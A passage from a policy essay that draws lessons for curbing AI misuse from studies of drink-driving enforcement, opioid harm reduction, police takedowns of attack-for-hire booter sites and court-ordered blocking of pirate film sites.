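A hosted model is more like household gas, because the operator can replace it for every user at once. A design change may not reach existing users if the developer has published the weights. Limits on quantity have the same weakness. Smaller packs of paracetamol work because people use up their tablets and have to buy more. A company can cap the number of images an account makes in a day, but someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely.

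With AI, risk compensation may occur among the people responsible for preventing harm. Safeguards don't make fraudsters more reckless, because they protect the victims and not the fraudsters. But a school that trusts an app's filter may put less effort into teaching pupils about fake images, and a bank that believes chatbots refuse to write scam messages may check payments less carefully. Old copies of models would make such mistakes more harmful, because a new model's filter doesn't stop images or messages made with an earlier one.

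## Policing dangerous behaviour and reducing its damage

Drink-driving laws leave both alcohol and cars on sale and punish people who combine them. Researchers have measured this use control for decades, and it works best when drivers can see the police enforcing it. Health services also run harm reduction programmes for people who keep using drugs, such as those that hand out clean syringes or an overdose antidote. Some of these programmes save many lives, but researchers still dispute whether others encourage drug use.

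### Breath tests, lower limits and ignition locks

In the United States, 103,341 people died in crashes involving alcohol between 2010 and 2019, according to *Optimizing sobriety checkpoints to maximize public health benefits and minimize operational costs*. Police often respond with checkpoints, where they stop passing cars and test drivers' breath. Under random breath testing they can test anyone they stop, but under selective testing they can test only drivers they suspect of drinking.

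*Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* describes a review of checkpoint studies, which found that crashes fell by 17% on average. The estimate drops to 14% after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. New Zealand seems to have done better with compulsory testing. *Cost-utility analysis of an alcohol policy in Thailand* cites a 50% fall there in late-night crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Alcohol causes a much larger share of crashes late at night than during the day, so total crashes may have fallen by less.

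Lowering the legal limit without more enforcement has a weaker record. In December 2014 Scotland cut its drink-driving limit from 0.08 to 0.05 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood, while England and Wales kept the old one. Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits*, compared weekly accident rates in the two areas for about two years before and after the change. Scotland's rate stayed the same while the rate in England and Wales fell by about 6%, so Scotland's rate rose by about 7% relative to theirs. This doesn't mean that the stricter limit caused accidents. The gap was smaller for serious and fatal accidents and could easily have been due to chance.

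Scotland had no random breath testing, added no police enforcement and didn't keep up its publicity campaign. Haghpanahan and colleagues consider this the most plausible reason for the result. They also suggest that the drivers who cause most drunken crashes may have ignored the new limit, as they had the old one.

Lower drink-driving limits have sometimes worked without random testing. New South Wales and Queensland made the same cut in the early 1980s, before they introduced random tests, and fatal accidents fell by 8% and 18% respectively. Drink-driving was more socially acceptable then, so there may have been more of it for a new limit to prevent. In a study of 15 European countries, limits of 0.05 or lower were associated with 7.4% fewer deaths for the distance driven. Adjusting for random testing reduced the difference to 4.3%, which was no longer statistically significant, so testing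 probably accounted for part of the apparent benefit of lower limits.

An ignition interlock is a breathalyser wired into a car, which won't start if the driver has drunk too much. Many American states require one for convicted drink-drivers. This is a supply control on one person, like closing an abusive user's chatbot account. *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that states requiring interlocks for all convicted drink-drivers had 26% fewer drivers over the 0.08 limit in fatal crashes than states with no such law, while states requiring them only for repeat offenders had 9% fewer.

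The 26% figure is surprisingly large. *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* points out that most drivers in fatal crashes involving alcohol have no earlier conviction. An interlock order couldn't have stopped them. The threat of one may have deterred some drivers, and states that passed the strictest laws may also have policed drink-driving more strictly in other ways.

Some of the progress on American roads came from a supply control. By 1988 every state had set its minimum drinking age at 21, which stopped shops and bars from selling alcohol to people under that age but not to anyone older. *Latest Approaches* cites an estimate that this prevented more than 17,300 traffic deaths from 1976 onwards. Restricting supply to a small, high-risk group evidently can work alongside policing, even though Prohibition struggled to restrict everyone.

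### Why the risk of being caught matters more than the penalty

*Deterrence*, a 2013 review of the research by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, argues that the certainty of apprehension deters offenders more than the severity of what follows. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, describes the certainty of being caught as "vastly more powerful" than the punishment. A purely calculating driver would instead multiply the size of a fine by the chance of having to pay it, so doubling the fine would deter that driver as much as doubling the chance of being caught.

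This is partly because a penalty can't deter people who haven't heard of it, and according to the US Office of Justice Programs, criminals know little about the penalties for specific crimes. But drivers do notice police at the roadside, and *Scheduling optimisation of alcohol test sites* notes that they judge their chance of being caught by how much enforcement they see.

That chance can be very low. *Prevention of Drinking and Driving* gives a 1990s American estimate of one arrest for every 300 to 1,000 drunk-driving trips. At that rate, someone who drove home drunk every Friday could expect an arrest once every 6 to 19 years. A heavier fine would hardly deter that driver, but a checkpoint on the road home might.

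Police who want to deter drink-driving may have to accept catching fewer drivers per test. In South Australia, targeted testing caught 29 drink-drivers per 1,000 tests, compared with 5.7 for other testing. A police force that measured success by arrests would therefore give up random tests, even though they make drivers aware that anyone could be tested. Successful deterrence also leaves fewer drink-drivers to catch.

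A quick penalty may also help. California lowered its blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.08% and six months later let police seize the licence of any driver over the limit on the spot. Fatal crashes involving alcohol fell by 12%. One study cited in *Preventing Impaired Driving* found that most of the effect came after the licence law, although the two changes were too close together to separate their effects with confidence.

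Enforcement can lose its effect when drivers discover how little of it there is. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found in the 1970s that Britain's first legal alcohol limit for drivers, introduced in 1967, reduced casualties sharply, but that much of the benefit wore off within a few years. He attributed this to drivers learning that they were unlikely to be tested. In the United States, arrests for drunk driving fell from 1.9 million in 1983 to 1.4 million in 1994. In 1995, 23% of drivers thought it very likely that police would stop someone who drove after drinking, down from 26% two years earlier.

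Less testing doesn't always lead to more accidents, however. English police carried out 25% fewer breath tests in 2015 than in 2011, but Haghpanahan and colleagues found that accident rates in England and Wales fell during their study. Safer cars and changing attitudes may have outweighed the effect of reduced enforcement. The study's figures also cover all accidents, so a small rise in those caused by alcohol could have gone unnoticed.

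### Opioid treatment and naloxone

Harm reduction programmes are designed on the assumption that many people will continue a dangerous habit. For people addicted to opioids, the best-supported measure is opioid agonist treatment, in which a doctor prescribes methadone or buprenorphine to replace street drugs. *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (Sordo, Barrio and colleagues, 2017) combined 19 cohort studies of 122,885 people treated with methadone and 15,831 treated with buprenorphine. The table gives deaths per 1,000 people per year.

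| Treatment | All deaths, during treatment | All deaths, after leaving | Overdose deaths, during treatment | Overdose deaths, after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methadone | 11.3 | 36.1 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| Buprenorphine | 4.3 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 4.6 |

The patients differed between studies, so the lower figures for buprenorphine don't show that it is the safer drug. People who stay in treatment may also be healthier or more motivated than people who leave, which would make treatment look better than it is. Five of the methadone studies adjusted for differences such as age, other illnesses and severity of drug use. The gap in deaths stayed the same in two of them and grew in the other three, so these differences don't explain it. Motivation is harder to measure and might still explain some of it.

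The risk of death is also highest at the start of treatment and just after it ends. Among methadone patients, the death rate fell from 37.4 to 6.4 per 1,000 people per year over the first four weeks. In the two weeks after people left, it was between 24.1 and 35.2. A clinic whose patients soon drop out may therefore save far fewer lives than one would expect from the averages.

Opioid agonist treatment still appears to have a large benefit across whole populations. *Modeling the population‐level impact of opioid agonist treatment on mortality* estimated that it prevented more than 4,000 deaths in New South Wales between 2001 and 2020 and reduced total deaths among the 49,359 people who received it by 36%. In Scotland, drug-related deaths in a cohort of patients receiving this treatment more than tripled between 2011–12 and 2019–20, according to *Cohort Profile*, but their risk of dying was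 on average 70% lower while they were in treatment than while they were out of it. Treatment was still protecting people, but drug use had become so much more dangerous that deaths rose.

Naloxone can reverse an opioid overdose if someone gives it in time. In 2006, Massachusetts began training drug users, their friends and their families to give it as a nasal spray. *Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution* (Walley, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) covers 19 communities with many overdoses, from 2002 to 2009. Compared with places and years without the programme, opioid overdose death rates were 27% lower where it had trained up to 100 people per 100,000 residents, and 46% lower where it had trained more.

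People trained by the programme reported 327 rescue attempts, and drug users made 87% of them. Naloxone worked in 150 of the 153 attempts with a recorded result, and the other three people survived with emergency care. These reports make it plausible that the programme caused the fall in deaths. But all 19 communities had joined by 2008, so for the last two years Walley and colleagues could compare them only with earlier years and with places that had trained fewer people. When the researchers divided the communities at the median level of training instead, the fall was statistically significant only in the group with less training.

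*Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* later covered all 351 Massachusetts municipalities. Opioid death rates fell over time in places where pharmacies began supplying naloxone without an individual prescription, compared with places where pharmacies didn't.

A large randomised trial, the HEALing Communities Study, published in 2024, had a less encouraging result. It assigned 67 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio either to start a programme immediately or to wait. The programme helped communities with naloxone distribution, opioid treatment and safer prescribing. In the year of comparison, the communities that started immediately had 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 people, against 51.7 in those that waited. After adjustment, the death rate was 9% lower, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 9% higher.

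When that year began, the communities had started only 38% of the measures they eventually carried out. The pandemic had delayed the rollout, and fentanyl was making the drug supply more dangerous. The trial therefore shows how hard it is to expand these services quickly across whole communities, but it is much weaker evidence on whether methadone or naloxone protects the people who receive it.

### Syringe exchanges and supervised consumption sites

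Syringe exchanges give out sterile needles and collect used ones so that people who inject drugs don't infect each other. *Overdose Education and Naloxone Distribution Within Syringe Service Programs* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence linking the exchanges to a 58% reduction in new HIV infections among them.

Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, compared 79 American counties where a syringe exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 with counties that had none. In Packham's preferred model, an exchange reduced HIV diagnoses by 15.4%, or about one a year per 100,000 residents, but increased opioid deaths by 21.6%, or about two a year per 100,000.

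Free equipment makes injecting cheaper, and an exchange may introduce people to sellers of stronger drugs. Packham found that the rise in deaths came mainly from exchanges that opened in 2013 or later, when fentanyl was spreading. Opioid-related emergency visits and arrests for possession also rose. At one exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1% of clients accepted a referral to treatment.

The result on deaths held up well in Packham's own checks. Deaths had followed similar trends in both groups of counties before the exchanges opened. Packham ran the analysis in 105 different ways, and the estimated effect on opioid deaths was positive every time and statistically significant at the usual 5% level in 76. The HIV result was weaker. The estimated effect was negative in 95 versions, but only 24 estimates were significant even at a looser 10% level.

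Still, counties don't open exchanges at random. Officials may open one because they expect a drug problem to get worse, and fentanyl may have reached those counties before others in the same state. Packham's preferred model compares counties within a state in the same year, which accounts for statewide changes but not local ones like these. The data also don't distinguish exchanges with many services from those that offer little besides needles. McKenna makes similar criticisms in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real-World Drug Environments*.

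Benefits and harms may also occur in different places. In urban counties, HIV diagnoses fell clearly, by 1.1 per 100,000, while the rise in opioid deaths could have been chance. In rural counties, deaths rose by 2.5 per 100,000, though this was significant only at the looser level, and HIV hardly changed. Packham's figures therefore make an exchange easier to justify in a city with many HIV cases than in a rural county with few cases and little treatment nearby.

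Researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz expect closures to increase deaths. In the worst case they simulated, cuts in federal funding for American exchanges would cause 39,600 additional deaths over five years. But the simulation's results depend on the effects the researchers assumed, so it can't show whether Packham's estimate is wrong.

At supervised consumption sites, people take drugs they have brought while staff watch for overdoses. Vancouver opened North America's first such facility, Insite, in 2003. Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011) found in *Reduction in overdose mortality* that overdose deaths fell by 35% near Insite and by 9.3% in the rest of the city. The difference between the two declines was only just statistically significant. Insite had 12 seats in a neighbourhood with about 5,000 people who injected drugs, and more than 70% of its frequent users lived within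 four blocks, so it could not have had much effect citywide.

Toronto opened nine supervised consumption sites in 2017. *Overdose mortality incidence and supervised consumption services in Toronto, Canada* (Rammohan, Gaines and colleagues, 2024) found that the overdose death rate within 500 metres of a site fell by 67% after the sites opened. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *Here's what happened to overdose deaths in Toronto neighbourhoods* reports that the reduction extended as far as five kilometres. If people in Toronto are as unwilling to travel as those in Vancouver, the sites are unlikely to explain the fall at that distance. Something else may have been reducing deaths in the same neighbourhoods. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality*, a systematic review by Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues (2025), cautions that results may depend on the study's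 design, the size of the area and local conditions.

### Does protection encourage people to take risks?

Peltzman's objection to seat belts was moral hazard, the idea that protection encourages people to take risks. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) applied this idea to naloxone in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*. If an overdose is less likely to kill, people may use more opioids or stronger ones. Naloxone also keeps alive people who then continue to use drugs, which would increase drug use even if nobody became more reckless. This second effect is hard to regard as a reason to withhold naloxone.

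As with Peltzman's drivers, behaviour would have to change a lot to cancel the benefit. If naloxone reduced the risk of dying from each dose by 30%, people would have to take 43% more doses for deaths to stay the same. Doleac and Mukherjee tested for such a change by comparing states that passed laws widening naloxone access at different times. The published version, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), reports that the laws increased opioid-related emergency visits and theft, with no measurable net fall in deaths. The 2018 version reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest. Doleac and Mukherjee still see an important role for naloxone, but think it may do little to reduce the national death toll without other measures.

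More emergency visits don't necessarily mean more drug use. If a friend revives someone with naloxone and calls an ambulance, a person who would have died at home goes to hospital instead. *With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) also reached different results on similar laws, finding that naloxone laws were associated with 9 to 11% fewer opioid deaths between 1999 and 2014 and that recreational use of prescription painkillers didn't increase.

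The most direct challenge is Alexeev's *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)* (January 2026), which reanalysed the effect of the laws and reported that the earlier study had used wrong dates for them, Google search data of unverifiable origin and invalid statistical tests. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in emergency admissions. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that 15 states were missing hospital data for some quarters and that the data for ten states didn't match the original study.

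Alexeev's result removes the main evidence that naloxone laws encourage riskier drug use, but it doesn't show that the laws save lives. The laws also differ in how much easier they make it to get naloxone. Passing one doesn't in itself supply anyone with the drug, just as Scotland's new limit didn't put more police on the road. Walley and colleagues measured how many people a programme had trained, and found fewer deaths but no significant change in hospital use.

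Naloxone is also unlikely to cause much recklessness, because a person who has lost consciousness can't take it. Someone else has to be there, have a spray and recognise the overdose. The case for moral hazard is stronger for syringe exchanges, because users control the protection themselves and Packham found a rise in deaths, though local differences in fentanyl might explain that rise.

### Oregon and the arrival of fentanyl

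Oregon voters approved Measure 110, which from February 2021 replaced criminal charges for possessing small amounts of illegal drugs with a $100 fine. The state was also supposed to expand treatment. Selling drugs remained a crime, so the measure weakened a control on use without making supply legal.

Overdose deaths then rose steeply. Two studies published in 2023 used the synthetic control method to estimate the measure's effect on these deaths. The economist Noah Spencer estimated that it had caused 182 additional deaths in 2021, while Spruha Joshi and colleagues found no clear effect in its first year. The choice of comparison states matters a great deal because fentanyl was spreading west and took hold in Oregon at about the time the measure came into force.

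Suppose fentanyl causes 200 additional deaths in any state during the year it arrives. If it reached the comparison states three years before Oregon, their increase in deaths would fall outside the year being studied. The analysis would then count all 200 of Oregon's additional deaths as effects of the new law, even if the law caused none of them.

Michael Zoorob and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024 by adjusting for fentanyl's spread in each state, which they tracked using its share of drug seizures. Measure 110 was associated with more overdose deaths before this adjustment but not after it. The adjustment could hide a real effect if decriminalisation had helped fentanyl to spread, but fentanyl also spread through western states that kept criminal penalties. The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that the measure caused the rise in deaths, although it can't rule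 out a small effect. Oregon made possession a crime again in September 2024.

### When the victim is someone else

People who collect clean needles want to avoid HIV, so a needle exchange only has to make protection cheap and convenient. A fraudster or a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate doesn't suffer the harm and has no reason to switch to a safer method. For AI misuse of this kind, harm reduction has to help the victim, for example by removing the image or returning the money. Like naloxone for an opioid overdose, these remedies work only if someone notices the harm in time, and victims of fake images may not.

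Moral hazard is also less of a concern here, because help for victims, like safeguards in AI models, doesn't protect the offender. It could make victims careless, but this is unlikely for a girl who only posted a holiday photo. The risk is greater with fraud refunds, because customers who expect their bank to repay them might check less carefully before sending money.

Drink-driving is a closer model for policing AI misuse than drug use is. Drunk drivers endanger other people with a tool that most people use responsibly, and the police can act against them without taking everyone's cars away. But most drunk drivers don't want to hurt anyone, whereas a fraudster succeeds only if the victim loses money. Drivers also have to use public roads, where the police can quickly get evidence against them with a breath test. A scammer can work from another country under a false name, and the text of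 an email doesn't prove who sent it.

AI could make offenders harder to deter by increasing the number of offences. If investigators can solve 100 cases a year, they solve 10% of 1,000 offences but only 1% of 10,000. People who commit many offences are still more likely to be caught than those who commit one, because a single traceable payment or account may be enough to identify them. But a person who makes one fake image would have less to fear unless investigators could handle more cases.

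The evidence on certainty is therefore most useful where investigators can identify people fairly easily. If police obtain the customer records of an illegal online service, they can warn its customers. A school can often find out which pupil made an image, because pupils tend to share such images with people they know. New Jersey's maximum fine of $30,000 is unlikely to deter a 15-year-old who has never heard of it, but seeing the school identify a classmate within a week might.

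## Closing illegal websites and blocking pirated films

Police and courts have spent more than a decade closing websites that sell cyberattacks and blocking sites that offer pirated films. These measures resemble controls on AI tools more closely than bans on alcohol or drugs do, because a film costs almost nothing to copy and an attack website costs little to rebuild. Sellers of attacks recovered within weeks, even after police seized dozens of sites at once. Blocks on pirate sites moved some viewers to paid services, but the main studies followed those viewers for only three months.

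### Attacks for hire

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers need almost no technical skill. Teenagers use booters to disrupt online school exams or disconnect opponents from a game. In a common type of attack, the booter sends small requests to badly configured computers around the world and forges the victim's address as the sender. The computers then send much larger replies to the victim.

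*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of what was then the largest campaign against booters. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those operating. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized another 13 addresses belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had come back after losing an address in December.

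The researchers hosted the warning page shown at the seized addresses, so they could count the people who still visited. For visits before the seizures and visits to returning sites, they used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. They also had four counts of attacks. Two came from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to look badly configured and record the requests attackers send them. The third came from alerts from customers of the network company Netscout, which cover more types of attack but miss many small ones. The fourth was the running total that most booters display on their sites, which the researchers copied every Monday. Booters have a reason to exaggerate these totals, since they use them to impress customers, but a sudden jump would be easy to notice.

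Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. Most of the new addresses closely resembled the old ones, often with only the ending changed. But the returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than the originals.

Vu and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% after the first wave. The table shows how much this estimate varies by source. Its last column gives their regression results, adjusted for season and trend and converted to percentages.

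| Source | Attacks per week, before and after the first wave | Fall after allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 → 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 → 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 → 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | 13% |

Even these estimates may be too high. Attacks often fall around Christmas, and they fell significantly in two of the four sources in December 2021, when there were no seizures. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper limit. The fall after the first wave of seizures lasted about six weeks at most, and the Hopscotch count then rose above its earlier level. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four sources.

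The returning booters never regained their visitors, but the number of attacks still recovered. Counting only visits to the seized sites and their successors would have made the operation look like a lasting success. Two major booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the rest of the recovery to many smaller services.

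The customers were mostly beginners. Only about 2% of visits to the warning page came through a service that hides the visitor's location, and three-quarters of visitors tried just one of the seized sites. Some of these beginners probably gave up when their usual site disappeared. But the other quarter of visitors already knew of several booters, and a few persistent customers can order many attacks.

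### Closing the marketplace

Some earlier measures made booters harder to find or pay for. In October 2016 the owner of HackForums, a large hacking forum, removed the section where booters advertised, after a phone call with an FBI agent. Collier, Thomas and colleagues estimated in *Booting the Booters* (2019) that attacks then fell by about 30% for 13 weeks, although the ban didn't close any booter. By comparison, attacks fell by about 32% for ten weeks after the FBI seized 15 booter addresses and announced three arrests in December 2018. They fell by 21% for three weeks after the closure of a single large booter, Webstresser.

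This suggests that making booters harder to find can reduce attacks as much as seizing sites does. But police had arrested the alleged operators of two well-known booters in the weeks before the HackForums ban, so the ban may not explain the whole drop. Collier and colleagues also looked first for periods when attacks were unusually low and then matched them to events, which makes it easier to attribute a chance dip to an event.

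Payment companies can add another obstacle. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators.

### Warning the customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency tried a control on use. It bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts warned that such attacks are illegal, which many customers didn't know. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

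Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American victims, assuming that most attackers choose targets in their own country. During 2017 the trend line for attacks had a slope of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States. During the campaign the British slope fell to −0.1, while the American slope rose to 6.8. The difference-in-differences estimate is (−0.1 − 3.2) − (6.8 − 5.3) = −4.8, which more than offsets Britain's earlier growth.

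A British court had sentenced a teenager for his part in vDOS just before the adverts began, which could explain some of the early effect. But attacks on Britain fell for only about three weeks after that sentence, while the flat trend lasted six months or more. The adverts stopped attacks from increasing but did not reduce them, and growth resumed after August 2018. Like roadside breath tests, the adverts seem to have worked only while people could see them. Police in other European countries later ran similar adverts, with mixed results.

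Before the 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then showed them a warning. The agency wanted customers to wonder whether the next booter they tried belonged to the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, most of them within about a week. Users on Hack Forums were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier, although Vu and colleagues caution that nobody can trace such a change to a single measure.

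The latest large operation relied much more on warnings. In April 2026, police in 21 countries sent more than 75,000 emails and letters to people they had identified as booter customers, according to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). They also took down 53 web addresses and arrested four people. Police had uncovered about three million accounts, or roughly 40 for every warning sent. Because they sent the warnings and closed the sites at the same time, a later fall in attacks would not show which measure had worked.

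In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter with more than 550,000 users by one estimate. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, notes that the department had already seized another of its addresses in 2022. The service evidently survived that seizure. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that attacks may be becoming less frequent, partly because of law enforcement, but more intense, as attackers use hijacked cloud servers and bigger networks of hijacked computers. If so, the number of attacks may be falling faster than the harm they do.

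### Blocking one pirate site, then 19, then 53

In 2012, British courts ordered the country's six largest internet providers, which served 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay, the most popular pirate site. They ordered blocks on 19 more sites in November 2013 and on another 53 a year later. The blocks left the films online, and users could get around them by visiting another pirate site or a copy of the blocked one at a new address, or by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

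*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) had no unblocked region for comparison, so it compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand, much as research on OxyContin compared states by their earlier rates of misuse. Someone who had visited the sites every day lost far more than someone who had never used them. If the blocks pushed people towards legal sites, legal viewing should therefore have risen most among the heaviest users of the blocked ones.

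The analysis of the 2014 blocks used the browsing records of 24,620 people from the three months before and the three months after the month of the blocks. The table shows average monthly visits per person.

| Earlier monthly visits to the blocked sites | People | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 19,525 | 3.7 → 4.5 | 1.5 → 2.2 |
| 1–5 | 3,323 | 9.9 → 7.9 | 1.4 → 2.2 |
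| 5–10 | 798 | 20.6 → 11.8 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| 10–50 | 852 | 47.0 → 24.9 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| More than 50 | 122 | 179.2 → 62.1 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

Danaher and colleagues estimated that the 2014 blocks increased legal streaming by 7 to 12% among people who had used the blocked sites, or about one extra visit to a service such as Netflix every four to six months. Visits to the remaining pirate sites also fell, though heavy users' visits had already been falling slightly before the blocks.

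The averages in the table show the rise in legal streaming less clearly than the regression estimate does. People who had visited the blocked sites between 5 and 50 times a month increased their legal visits by less than people who had hardly used them. Only the 122 heaviest users had a clearly larger increase. The averages also include people who joined or left the study partway through, whereas the regression compares each person with their own past, and the effect is similar among those who stayed throughout. But because the regression assumes a steady relationship between earlier piracy and later legal use, a few extremely heavy users can strongly influence the result.

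Blocking 19 sites in 2013 raised legal use by an estimated 8%. Smith's summary of an earlier version of *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* put the figure at 12%. These estimates are less certain because the data company released only averages for ten groups of users for 2012 and 2013.

Blocking The Pirate Bay alone produced no lasting rise in legal use. Its users visited VPN services and other torrent sites, which help people download films from one another, more often. Among its heaviest users, monthly visits to the site fell from 231 to 12 per person, while visits to other torrent sites rose from 80 to 103. The increase was only about a tenth of the decrease, but one visit can lead to several downloads, so the figures don't show how much piracy the block prevented. Danaher and colleagues cite a study of a similar block in the Netherlands that found no lasting decrease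 in total piracy.

### Is it the search or the fear?

Danaher and colleagues think the number of blocked sites explains the difference. When only one site is blocked, most of its users already know another that works and isn't full of malicious software. Blocking dozens makes users more likely to have to search for a new site, learn how to use it and decide whether to trust it, and some people then find a paid service easier.

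Another possibility is that a large round of blocks frightens people by signalling stricter enforcement. Danaher and colleagues argue against this because fear should have reduced visits to both file-hosting and torrent sites, but in 2013 visits fell only at file-hosting sites. Greater difficulty finding films could explain the pattern, since many of the blocked sites were link sites, which store no films but list links to films on file hosts. However, heavy pirates were already visiting torrent sites more often before the 2013 blocks, so that trend could have hidden a deterrent effect.

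Better evidence on the effect of making pirated films harder to find comes from a randomised experiment in which researchers moved links to those films lower in people's search results. This caused a significant increase in legal viewing. Randomisation avoids the problem of earlier trends, and nobody had threatened the participants.

The later British blocks may have worked better partly because people had more paid streaming services to switch to. Netflix started in Britain in January 2012, a few months before the Pirate Bay block, and few people used paid streaming then.

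### Removing the films or only the links

Police and prosecutors have also shut down some pirate sites, with different results depending on whether the site stored films or only linked to them. Megaupload held more than 25 petabytes of files, most of them pirated. When American authorities closed it in 2012, links to those files on other websites stopped working, and digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5 to 8.5%. Kino.to, a popular German site, only listed links to films stored elsewhere. After it closed, new link sites replaced it, people used other pirate sites more, and legal viewing did not increase.

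*From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) found an exception in Brazil to the apparent lesson that governments should go after pirated files and not the links to them. In November 2015, federal police closed MegafilmesHD, a link site with about 60 million visits a month. The study followed 2,557 internet users for three months before the closure and three months after, again using earlier visits to the site as the measure of exposure. People who had used MegafilmesHD increased their visits to other link sites by 20%, but they also visited Netflix 6% more often and spent 11% more time there.

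The researchers suggest that popularity explains the difference from Germany, since 40% of their Brazilian users had visited MegafilmesHD, while only 17% of users in the German study had visited Kino.to. MegafilmesHD also had a convenient Portuguese menu and many films with Portuguese subtitles. But popularity can't be the whole explanation, because The Pirate Bay was also the leading piracy site in Britain when it was blocked there.

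Most of the piracy lost when MegafilmesHD closed in Brazil did not move to other sites. The average person in the study spent about 84 minutes a month on link sites, including MegafilmesHD, before the closure and about 50 minutes afterwards. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it shows that a closure can reduce the total time spent on link sites even if it sends some people to rivals.

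Women moved to other pirate sites less than men did. Professionals and people in the biggest cities moved to these sites more, perhaps because they were better at finding them. Unemployed people were less likely to spend extra time on Netflix. The researchers tested many such differences in a fairly small group, so some may be due to chance.

### Results that disagree

Blocks can reduce piracy without increasing legal use. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a study by Reis and colleagues of 100,000 randomly sampled customers of a telecoms company, probably in Portugal. After the blocks, internet traffic fell among people who used BitTorrent, a common way to share pirated films, and it did not noticeably recover. Yet these people bought no more of the paid services the study covered, and their television viewing rose by only two and a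 half minutes. Streaming services such as Netflix were still scarce in the country. Searches for VPNs and other ways around the blocks rose sharply at first, then returned to normal, perhaps because the most determined users had found what they needed.

By contrast, researchers from Chapman University and Carnegie Mellon University found that blocking pirate sites increased the use of legal sites by 8.1% in India in 2019, 3.1% in India in 2020, and 5.2% in Brazil in 2021. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports that the blocks also sent more people to pirate sites that were still available.

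Much of the favourable evidence comes from the same small group of researchers. The British study of 2020 and the Brazilian study of 2025 were both part of a Carnegie Mellon programme that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios. The British study states that nobody outside the research team had any control over it, and it reports that the block on The Pirate Bay failed. Still, independent teams should repeat these studies, especially over longer periods, because after three months many users may not yet have found a new pirate site they trust.

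The effects of enforcement against users can also be short-lived. Danaher and colleagues cite research on a Swedish law that made it easier for copyright holders to sue people who shared music. Music sales rose by 36% for six months, then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

### When there is nothing legal to switch to

A film pirate can switch to Netflix and still watch a film. A person who wants a fake nude of a classmate can't get one legally, so they must give up or keep looking. The rise in legal streaming is therefore weak evidence of how many people would stop misusing AI if they lost their usual tool. The fall in total piracy is more relevant, but legal services probably caused part of it by giving people an alternative. Booter customers also have no legal way to knock an opponent offline, and the number of attacks recovered in six weeks.

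### Services that must run and files that need only copying

Booters, like nudify websites, need someone to keep them running. In December 2022 police mainly seized the booters' web addresses, which operators could replace within hours or days. Operators of nudify websites would probably return just as quickly if they lost only an address, and more slowly if they also lost their computing power and payment accounts.

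An open-weight model is more like a pirated film than a site like Megaupload. Closing Megaupload worked partly because its collection would have taken enormous effort to replace. A 10-gigabyte image model is 2.5 million times smaller than that collection, and one volunteer could upload it again in an afternoon.

Making sources harder to find also affects model users differently. Film pirates need a working site each time they want a new film, and booter customers need one for each attack. Someone who downloads a model needs to find it only once, so the added difficulty hinders only people who don't have the model yet or want a newer version.

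## Fake sexual images after bans, shutdowns and new laws

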